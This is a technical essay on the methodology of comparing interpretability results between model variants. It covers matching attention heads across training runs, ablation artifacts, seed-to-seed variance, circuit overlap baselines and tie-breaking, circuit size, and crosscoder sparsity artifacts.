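Heads with the same number in two separately trained models don't necessarily correspond, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Kerce's models have six heads per layer. If exactly two heads in the same layer of the control correspond to the supervised model's heads 4 and 5, and are equally likely to be in any position, there is a 1 in 15 chance that they are also numbered 4 and 5, and a 40% chance that neither is.

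Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads by what they attend to:

1. Run both models on the same prompts and save every head's attention weights.
2. Compare a head from the first model with every head in the same layer of the second, using the cosine similarity of their attention weights, averaged over the prompts.
3. Take the most similar head as the match, and keep the similarity as a measure of how good the match is.

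The third step always returns a head, even when no good match exists. Bali and colleagues trained an eight-layer model repeatedly from different random starting weights. The best matches had an average similarity of 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. These models all shared one architecture, so matches between different variants may well be worse. An evaluator should set a minimum similarity in advance and report how many heads reach it.

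The head that performs a given function may be in a different layer in each version of a model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads that attend to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps across different runs. But in a model with 14 million parameters, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

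Choosing heads by function avoids this problem. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, compares ordinary transformers with models that have one tower for storing context and another for predicting the next token. In each model, Kim ablates the three heads that attend most to the previous token, choosing only from the storage tower in two-tower models. This rule can select differently numbered heads in different models. One set of control heads resembles the ablated heads in how widely and how far back they attend, and in the size of their output.

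Two heads that attend to the same words may still copy different information, so matching components by their effects compares their function more directly than matching them by attention pattern. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares features from separately trained sparse autoencoders by what ablating each one does to the output. If components are matched this way, the matching and the later comparison of effect sizes need different tasks. Otherwise the comparison is circular, because the components were chosen for having similar effects.

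### Ablation shock

An ablation does extra damage when it gives later layers values that were rare in training, and the amount of extra damage may differ between variants. In Kerce's models, for example, learned gates can reduce a head's output to almost zero. If the gates close more often in one model, its later layers were trained with more near-zero outputs from that head, so zeroing the head will do less of this extra damage.

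The table gives Kim's results for the rise in loss, in nats, from ablating the first layer that stores context.

| Model | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and prediction share weights | 3.45 | 0.80 |
| Separate towers of 12 layers each | 4.59 | 8.33 |

Under zero ablation, the layer seems 1.3 times as important in the model with separate towers as in the other model, but under mean ablation it seems about 10 times as important. Mean ablation isn't reliably less damaging than zero ablation, since it did more damage in the model with separate towers.

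The ranking of layers within a model was much more stable. The rank correlation between the two methods averaged at least 0.86 for every model and tower. It's therefore safer to claim that both variants depend most on their first layer than that one depends on it ten times as much. A claim about size is better supported by using at least two kinds of replacement, with averages taken from each variant's own activations, and reporting how far each replacement moves the activations from their normal range. A single figure can't summarize the ratio between variants if it changes as much as it does here.

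### Selection in the favored model

Researchers often find an interesting component in the new variant and then test its supposed equivalent in the control. This favors the new variant even if the two models don't differ. For example, if the effects of the six heads in a layer follow a normal distribution in both models, with a mean of 0.5 logits and a standard deviation of 0.3, the strongest head in the new variant will average 0.88 logits, while the head with the same number in the control will average 0.5. The new variant will seem to depend on its head 1.8 times as much as the control does.

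New prompts don't remove this bias, because the strongest head in the first model may really be strong. Selecting components separately in each variant by the same rule, then measuring their effects on prompts not used for selection, does remove it. To check for the bias, one can reverse the procedure by picking the strongest heads in the control and measuring their counterparts in the new variant. If the apparent advantage also reverses, it came from the selection.

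### Training runs as the unit of replication

Kerce tested 50 Winograd cases but only one model of each kind. Testing more cases would measure the difference between those two networks more precisely, but it couldn't establish whether the training method caused the difference, because retraining the control with another random seed might change its effects just as much.

Changing only the random seed can produce very large differences in effect size. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ten versions of the language model Pythia-160m that differ only in their seed. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate on the name task. The team copied the output of one head at a time from a prompt with a different answer and checked whether the model switched to that answer. Copying the best head's output switched the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one version but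 only 23.6% in another. A researcher comparing one model trained with a new method to one trained without it could easily mistake a seed difference of this size for a fourfold gain from the method.

The choice of checkpoint matters too. In one run that He and colleagues tracked in detail, the best single head was enough on 93% of prompts at its peak, but on only 29% later in the run. This change was hard to see from accuracy, which never dropped below 94% after step 20,000.

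Kim trained most of the main models twice, which shows what a single run would have missed. The table shows how much ablating the three strongest previous-token heads raises the loss, in nats, on words that the model could copy from earlier in the text. The two-tower model in the table has six layers in each tower.

| Training run | Ordinary transformer | Two-tower model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
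| First | 0.276 | 0.273 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.324 | 0.131 | 2.5 |

The architectures look the same in the first run, but in the second the ordinary transformer depends on these heads 2.5 times as much as the two-tower model does. Kim counts the size of an effect as replicated only if both runs agree in sign and differ by no more than a factor of 1.5. The two-tower result fails this test because its runs differ by a factor of 2.1. In a deeper version, the same head ablation passes (0.150 and 0.124), but ablating the last storage layer raises the loss by 2.26 nats in one run and 0.56 in the other. The threshold of 1.5 is arbitrary, but a rule like this prevents researchers from reporting only the more impressive run.

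Testing more prompts doesn't reduce the error that comes from variation between training runs. Suppose a head's effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, and between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit. Averaging over 50 prompts in one run gives a standard error of 0.17 logits, and using 5,000 prompts lowers it only to 0.10. Four runs with 50 different prompts each give 0.09, with 200 prompts in total.

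Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, worked out how much a given number of runs can prove without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Suppose there are n₁ runs of one variant and n₂ of the other, and every result from the first is larger than every result from the second, or the reverse. If the variants don't really differ, the probability of such a clean separation is at most

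2 × n₁! × n₂! / (n₁ + n₂)!

| Runs of each variant | Probability of complete separation by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.008 |

With one run of each version, the results will differ even if the method has no effect, so even a large gap proves nothing about the method. A test that doesn't assume a particular distribution needs at least four runs of each version to give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. A t-test can get below it with fewer runs, but it assumes the results are normally distributed, which two or three runs are too few to check.

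Chen and colleagues compared two methods of fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, with four runs of each. They measured how much fine-tuning changed the pattern of features that are active together, on a scale from 0 to 1. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers changed it by about 0.06 and preference training by 0.03 to 0.04, with no overlap between the two sets of runs. But pairs of supervised runs that differed only in their random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half the distance between the original model and a fine-tuned one.

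They also found that computing the pattern on a different type of GPU changed it about as much as using a different seed did. Both versions should therefore be measured the same way on the same hardware.

Fine-tuning a small model four times takes little compute, but training a large one from scratch four times usually takes more than a researcher has. With only one run of each variant, a researcher can still say that an ablation does more damage in one checkpoint than in the other, which may be enough for someone who plans to use those checkpoints. To attribute the difference to the training method, the researcher could repeat the experiment on smaller models with several seeds, though the result may not hold at the larger size.

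## Comparing circuits between two versions of a model

To test whether two versions of a model solve a task with equivalent components, or whether one uses fewer, researchers extract a circuit from each version and compare the circuits' components and sizes. Ablation effects alone are not enough for this, since they measure only how much a model depends on a component. Both comparisons need a baseline, because two faithful circuits can differ a lot even when they come from the same model.

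### Overlap and tied scores

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short, computer-generated proofs. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. An atomic proof needs one rule, such as proving "p and q" from a proof of p and a proof of q. A compositional proof combines rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". Some models were dense, with no limit on nonzero weights. The others were sparse, with 25% to 90% of their weights kept at zero during training. All the models then went through a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

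The main comparison is between a dense model and a 75% sparse one, each with 1,024 attention heads. For every task, Sheng and Fu scored each head by the number of circuit connections passing through it and listed the ten highest-scoring heads. On proofs that both models solved, the overlap (Jaccard index) between the two models' lists averaged 0.666, so the models seemed to share about eight of their top ten heads.

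But many heads had the same score, and the program broke ties by head number. Suppose 100 heads tie for first place in both models. Taking the first ten by number gives two identical lists and an overlap of 1, even though those ten scored no higher than the other 90. Drawing ten at random for each model gives an overlap of about 0.05. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, keeping the circuits and scores the same, the average overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

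A significance test would not have caught this, because the test drew its random lists from the heads that appeared in the real lists, and tie-breaking had chosen those heads. The random lists had an average overlap of 0.199, so the real lists' overlap of 0.666 looked far above chance (p < 0.001).

Sheng and Fu also ranked heads by how much the loss changed when they ablated each one. With this ranking, the overlap was 0.006, equivalent to a single shared head in one of the nine tasks. This is good evidence that heads with the same number don't have the same function in these two models, but weak evidence that the models lack equivalent heads, because heads are numbered arbitrarily in separate training runs.

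Their comparison of connections is less open to this objection because it does not depend on head numbers. They grouped each circuit's connections by layer, by the types of component they join, and by whether those components also belong to the circuits for atomic proofs. The ten highest-scoring groups in each model had an overlap of 0.163, or nearly three groups in common.

| Baseline for the connection groups | Overlap by chance | p-value for 0.163 |
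|---|---|---|
| Every group equally likely | 0.126 | 0.04 |
| Groups drawn according to each model's own scores | 0.155 | 0.32 |

The overlap's significance depends on the baseline. Sheng and Fu emphasize the second, which draws lists according to the groups' scores. This baseline is strict because if both models give high scores to the same groups, the drawn lists will overlap too, so it already includes some of the similarity the researcher is looking for. The result shows that the top-ten lists have little in common beyond what the scores already imply, but not that the two models work differently.

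The 75% sparse model also seems to be a special case. Overlap with the dense model exceeded the stricter baseline at 25% sparsity (0.287 against 0.215), 50% (0.326 against 0.186) and 90% (0.167 against 0.109).

A more useful comparison is the overlap between models that differ only in random seed. It was 0.363 for pairs of dense models and 0.549 for pairs of 75% sparse models, so dense and sparse models differ more from each other than either kind does across seeds. This suggests that sparsity changes the circuit. The evidence would be stronger if Sheng and Fu had given chance baselines for the seed comparisons, because these baselines can be high. Two extractions from the same sparse model overlapped by about 0.8, but random groups drawn from the same candidates would have overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

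### Bridge components

Sheng and Fu also looked for the parts of a circuit that combine simple skills. They define bridge components as those in the circuit for a compositional proof that don't belong to any of the circuits for the atomic proofs it builds on:

bridge share = bridge components / all components in the compositional circuit

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on compositional proofs most in the two groups of models that had first trained on both kinds of proof. Their accuracy rose by 25 and 31 percentage points, and their bridge shares were 34% and 16%, respectively, compared with at most 5% in the other groups. But of these two groups, the one with the larger gain had the smaller share, and Sheng and Fu don't treat the association as a measured effect size.

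They then ablated the bridge components. The table gives the 75% sparse model's accuracy on compositional proofs. For the last two columns, they removed equal numbers of bridge and other components, matched by type, layer and selection score.

| Goal | Intact | All bridge components removed | Matched bridge set removed | Matched other set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or r | 100% | 93% | 97% | 1–9% |
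| (p or q) and r | 99.5% | 94% | 94% | 0–1% |
| (p and q) or (r and s) | 99% | 46% | 79–86% | 0% |
| (p and q) and r | 99.5% | 40.5% | 81–86% | 0% |
| (p or q) or r | 97.5% | 29.5% | 84–92% | 0% |

Removing every bridge component left accuracy on the atomic proofs at 99.5% or higher. This is weak evidence of specificity because the definition of a bridge component almost guarantees it. Bridge components lie outside the circuits for atomic proofs, and those circuits preserve accuracy even when everything else is ablated. The drop in accuracy on compositional proofs is more informative. It was large on three tasks and small on two.

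Removing the matched sets of other components did far more damage than removing the bridge components, ruining the compositional proofs and most of the atomic ones. So bridge components are a fairly specific but less important part of the circuit in this model.

Sheng and Fu summarize this contrast with a relative selectivity score. They subtract the average accuracy drop on atomic proofs from the drop on compositional ones when the bridge components are removed, then subtract the same difference for the matched other set. The score can be high even when removing the bridge components has no effect. In the dense model, removing all of them left accuracy on "(p and q) or r" unchanged at 53.5%, but the score was 46.5 points. Removing the other set would produce this score if it reduced accuracy from 53.5% to zero on the compositional proofs and from 100% to zero on the atomic ones, since 0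 − (53.5 − 100) = 46.5. Readers can notice this only from the raw accuracies, which Sheng and Fu report beside the score.

They end with a list of what a study should state about its circuits:

- which circuit it reports, for example a compact one or a broader one that includes supporting connections
- the extraction rule and the pruning threshold
- how it scores components and breaks ties
- the random baseline
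- whether it treats the query and key of a head, which together decide where the head attends, as one component or two
- whether it compares heads, groups of connections or single weights
- any control experiments that limit the interpretation

Tie-breaking is probably the cheapest item to check, since it only takes a second run with the ties broken at random.

### Different circuits that work alike

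Low overlap between circuits from two versions of a model is weak evidence that the versions work differently if circuits from the same version overlap just as little. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured the overlap between circuits from the same model in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and the model should then copy the target. The team drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture. They extracted three circuits for each of these five kinds of input in each model, 75 in total, using ACDC, an algorithm that removes a connection whenever doing so changes the output by less than a set amount.

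In the largest model, two circuits for the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, and two circuits for different bands had 0.366. The difference of 0.019 is statistically reliable (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.030) but tiny compared with the variation within a band, where two circuits share only a little over half of their connections.

The team then tested whether the connections found for only one kind of input help with that kind in particular. They started with the connections shared by all five kinds, added those specific to one kind, and measured the gain in accuracy on each of the five.

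transfer efficiency = average gain on the other inputs / gain on the input the connections came from

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own input and by 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by 1 point. Connections that look specific to rare words therefore help almost as much with common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization.

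They also built a positive control, because a test that always finds "no difference" would give the same result. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. In six of these models, ablations had already shown that the two rules used different components, and the circuit comparison found differences in both structure and function. The method can evidently detect a real difference this large.

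The evidence for complete equivalence is a little weaker. When the team used mean ablation instead of values from another prompt, transfer efficiency in the largest model was only 66%, although the advantage on the original input was not statistically significant. The core alone got almost nothing right under mean ablation, so the gains are hard to compare.

The team found that the choice of which connections to keep during evaluation can also hide differences. Some evaluations keep only the connections in the circuit, while others keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In the largest model, the second method raised the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. A researcher who used it would conclude that the core is nearly sufficient, even though most of that accuracy comes from connections outside the core.

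The first step in comparing two versions of a model is to extract several circuits from each. Suppose circuits from version A have an average overlap of 0.39 with each other, circuits from version B have 0.45, and circuits from different versions have 0.37. The within-version average is 0.42, so the difference between versions lowers the overlap by only about 0.05. The rest of the distance from 1 should not be attributed to that difference, because circuits from the same version also differ from each other by that much.

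If one version was fine-tuned from the other, the researcher can also run each circuit's connections in the other version. If both circuits work equally well in both versions, the differences in their connections are poor evidence of a new mechanism. The circuits should be about the same size, though, because a larger circuit usually transfers better. In the largest Pythia model, for example, the larger circuits for rarer words got 92.1% right on common words, while the smaller circuits for common words got only 71.7% right on rarer ones.

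### What a smaller circuit means

Smaller circuits give a researcher less to inspect, but one version's circuits can be smaller than another's for several reasons. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) compares circle-detecting circuits in five versions of a handwritten-digit classifier. The version trained with Liu, Gan and Tegmark's penalty on long connections had the best circuit quality and sparsity. But a penalty that removes connections throughout a network tends to make every part of it sparser, including its circuits.

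In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while keeping most weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and individual channels) that reached a target loss with every other node fixed at its average. They measured the circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights between the nodes in this set. At comparable loss on the training data, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one.

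Matching on loss rules out one easy explanation, that the sparse model has simple circuits because it is a worse model overall. It leaves several other things unequal:

- **Skill on each task.** Equal average loss on Python code doesn't mean equal loss on closing strings. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. If the full dense model has a loss of 0.14 on some task and the sparse model has 0.02, the dense model's circuit can leave out very little before it misses the target.
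- **Connections per node.** Ten neurons that each read from 20 channels have 200 connections in a dense model. If only 1 weight in 20 is nonzero, they have about ten. The second circuit is 20 times smaller by this count, with exactly the same number of nodes.
- **Cost.** Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so the comparison would look very different at equal cost.

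The result is still useful despite the second point, because someone who wants to understand every connection has less work to do in the sparse model. But we can't conclude from the factor of 16 that the sparse model uses fewer neurons for a task. Counting nodes would help answer that question. Gao and colleagues also note that pruning connections directly would be better, which might shrink the dense model's circuits.

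I find their case studies more convincing than the ratio, even though the team chose the three circuits because they looked simple. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, but a successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a low count. Another circuit led to such a prediction. It determines whether the model closes one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. If that is right, a long list should dilute the signal until the model treats a nested list as a flat one. The full sparse model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

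Counts also depend on the cutoff the researcher chooses. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* includes ablation curves for induction (continuing a repeated sequence). It ranks heads by how strongly they attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, then ablates all heads above a threshold and lowers the threshold step by step.

| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Heads needed for the full effect |
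|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 2 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 4 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 6 to 11 |

The difference in circuit size between Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B depends on how much of the effect a circuit must account for. By the study's standard, Pythia spreads induction over up to five times as many heads as OLMo. But three heads already account for 94% of the effect in Pythia, so by a slightly looser standard its circuit has three heads and OLMo's has two. The accuracies are also very low. If they refer to the study's 2,000 synthetic sequences, Pythia got 81 right and OLMo got 20. The remaining 6% of Pythia's effect would then be about five sequences, far too few to establish that its circuit has eleven heads.

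Sheng and Fu found that changing the threshold can reverse a ranking. They compared models with different training histories by the smallest circuit that stayed within a loss limit. The models that had trained on both kinds of proof had the largest circuits at a limit of 0.04, but the models that had started from atomic proofs alone had the largest at limits of 0.08 or more. Plotting both versions' performance at every circuit size avoids this problem.

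### Shrinking a circuit by retraining

Researchers can also retrain a model so that a behavior needs fewer connections. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) does this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed.

1. Estimate the importance of every remaining connection and cut the weakest 30%.
2. Train the adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs through the connections that are left.
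3. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.) Otherwise, undo the cut and try a smaller one.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviors in eight models. The condensed circuits were smaller in 30 of 32 cases than those from EAP-IG, the best method that doesn't change the weights. On average they were smaller by a factor of 8.1, with a factor of about 18 on the name task and on induction, but only 2.7 on completing documentation for Python code.

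A repeated cycle of cutting and checking might find smaller circuits than a single ranking does, even without training. To control for this, Senthil Kumar ran the same cycle with the adapter switched off. The resulting circuits were larger than the condensed ones in 29 of 32 cases, by an average factor of 7.4, so nearly all of the reduction comes from changing the weights.

For the same reason, the smaller circuit need not describe the original model. A model might have two routes to the answer, each adding 2 logits. Retraining could strengthen the first route to 4 logits and make the second unnecessary. The outputs would be identical, but the circuit would be half the size. Someone who used the new circuit to disable the behavior in the original model would cut only the first route, and the second would still give the right answer.

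Senthil Kumar found that the condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original models on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. They also predicted the original models' mistakes better than unadapted circuits of the same size did, scoring 0.894 against 0.645 (guessing scores 0.5). This comparison was possible in only 11 cases. The adapter was trained to reproduce the original models' outputs, so these results don't show whether it produces those outputs in the same way the original models do.

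The evidence about internal structure is mixed. In nearly every case, the connections in the condensed circuit already ranked highly in the original model, which counts against a completely new mechanism. On the name task, the condensed circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. The circuit from the original weights had 61 heads, including 25 of the 26.

Another check suggests that retraining changed the mechanism. Senthil Kumar intervened on the signal that the S-Inhibition Heads carry in Wang and colleagues' account. The answer changed as the account predicts on 93.0% of prompt pairs in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit therefore follows the published explanation more closely than the model that the explanation describes does. Senthil Kumar therefore calls the circuit a sufficient part of the published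 mechanism and doesn't claim to have reconstructed the whole.

The count of connections also leaves out the adapter's own computation and anything that now happens inside a head or an MLP block, so a circuit with fewer connections could have more complicated parts.

Small circuits allow tests that are impossible on larger ones. Nineteen of the condensed circuits were small enough to try every subset of their connections, and 11 of those had no smaller subset that worked. A circuit with 400 connections has 2^400 subsets, which is too many to test. These tests are useful to a developer who plans to deploy the condensed model, whether or not the circuit describes the original model.

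### How reinforcement learning spreads attribution

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes which connections matter. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters before and after further training. It used edge attribution patching to estimate the importance of every connection while the models solved math problems. It then summarized the whole distribution of scores by their average size, an entropy-based measure of their diversity, and their kurtosis, rather than extracting a circuit.

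Kurtosis is high when a few scores are far larger than the rest. If one connection out of 100 has a score of 1 and the others have 0, the kurtosis is about 98. If ten have a score of 1, it is about 8.

At one typical setting, reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-Math's average score by 19%, raised its diversity measure from 0.17 to 0.25 and lowered its kurtosis from 357 to 223. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning engages more connections and spreads importance more evenly among them. However, on a second set of problems, DeepSeek-Math's average score fell slightly at three of the four settings.

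They also report that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, doesn't have the same consistent effects. But only one pair of models used DPO, and no other pair came from the same starting model, so the difference could just as easily be due to the model as to the training method. Applying both methods to the same starting model would settle this.

*Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) later repeated the measurements with four trained models on math, programming and logic problems. The average score rose and the kurtosis fell in all 12 combinations of model and problem type, but the result for the third measure did not reproduce. The third measure also differed between two equally healthy models, so the study concludes that this measure alone can't show what reinforcement learning changed.

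Supervised fine-tuning seems to do the opposite, at least on short-answer tasks. Senthil Kumar found that it concentrated attribution in 23 of 32 cases, with the effective number of important connections falling to 0.76 of its starting value. The study's reinforcement learning experiments were inconclusive, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods on the same tasks.

These figures don't measure circuit size. The scores come from gradients with every connection in place, so they can change when a model becomes more confident. Each model in Zhang and colleagues' study also processed its own written answers, although the team kept only problems that both models solved at similar length. Ablating the same number of top-ranked connections in each model would test the team's suggestion that reinforcement learning adds redundant routes. If it does, the trained model should lose less performance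 than the original.

### Patching one model into another

A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights, so each of its attention heads has an obvious counterpart in the original. Researchers can therefore patch activations between the two models instead of between prompts.

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the output of one head.
2. Run the original model on the same prompt, but replace that head's output with the saved one.
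3. Measure how much of the gap between the two models the patch closes.

Prakash and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied how versions of Llama-7B track which object is in which box, a skill that improved with fine-tuning on arithmetic. The original and fine-tuned models used largely the same circuit, and patching between them helped locate the parts that had improved.

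A patch can succeed even if fine-tuning left the head itself unchanged. If an early layer of the fine-tuned model encodes each object more clearly, every later head that uses that information will have a better output, and patching any of them may close part of the gap. To test whether the head itself changed, a researcher can copy only its weights into the original model and run it on the original activations. If the improvement disappears, it came from earlier layers.

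A failed patch is also ambiguous. Fine-tuning can preserve a circuit's function but move it to other heads, and the original model's later layers may be unable to use an activation that did not occur in training. Patching the original model's activation into the fine-tuned model helps with the second problem. If this removes the improvement, the improvement depends on whatever changed at or before that head.

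The method can't be applied directly to separately trained models, because their heads and directions don't naturally correspond. A researcher could train a map between the two sets of activations, but a flexible map might produce the right answer by itself, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed for maps between networks and algorithms.

### Features that only look new

A crosscoder compares two models' features by training one sparse autoencoder on both models' activations. Each feature has a single strength on a given token but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activation. If the direction for the original model has zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Researchers have used this to list features that appear in a chat model but not in its base model.

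Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the training objective can create such features by itself. The usual objective adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

penalty = λ × feature strength × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

Suppose λ is 1, the feature's strength is 1 whenever it is active, and a concept has size 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. For a concept of size t, the crosscoder learns a direction whose length n minimizes (t − n)² + n. The minimum is at n = t − 0.5, or at zero if that is negative. The chat direction therefore gets a length of 2.5 and the base direction gets zero, so the crosscoder labels the concept as new even though it is in both models.

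The penalty also does not favor representing a shared concept with a shared feature. One feature with a base direction and a chat direction, each of length 2, has a penalty of 4. Two features that are active on the same tokens, one with only the base direction and one with only the chat direction, have the same total penalty, 2 + 2. The crosscoder may therefore split a shared concept into two features, one of which appears unique to the chat model.

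Minder and colleagues reduced both problems by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active. Splitting a concept into two features then uses two of the allowed places instead of one, so the limit favors a single shared feature. There is also no longer a length penalty that shrinks weak directions to zero.

A researcher with an existing crosscoder can check each supposedly new feature by looking for it in the base model's activations. The researcher multiplies the feature's chat direction by its strength, then finds the multiple of the result that best fits those activations. In the first example, that multiple would be about 0.4 / 2.5, or 0.16, if the concept has the same direction in both models. A feature absent from the base model would give a multiple near zero.
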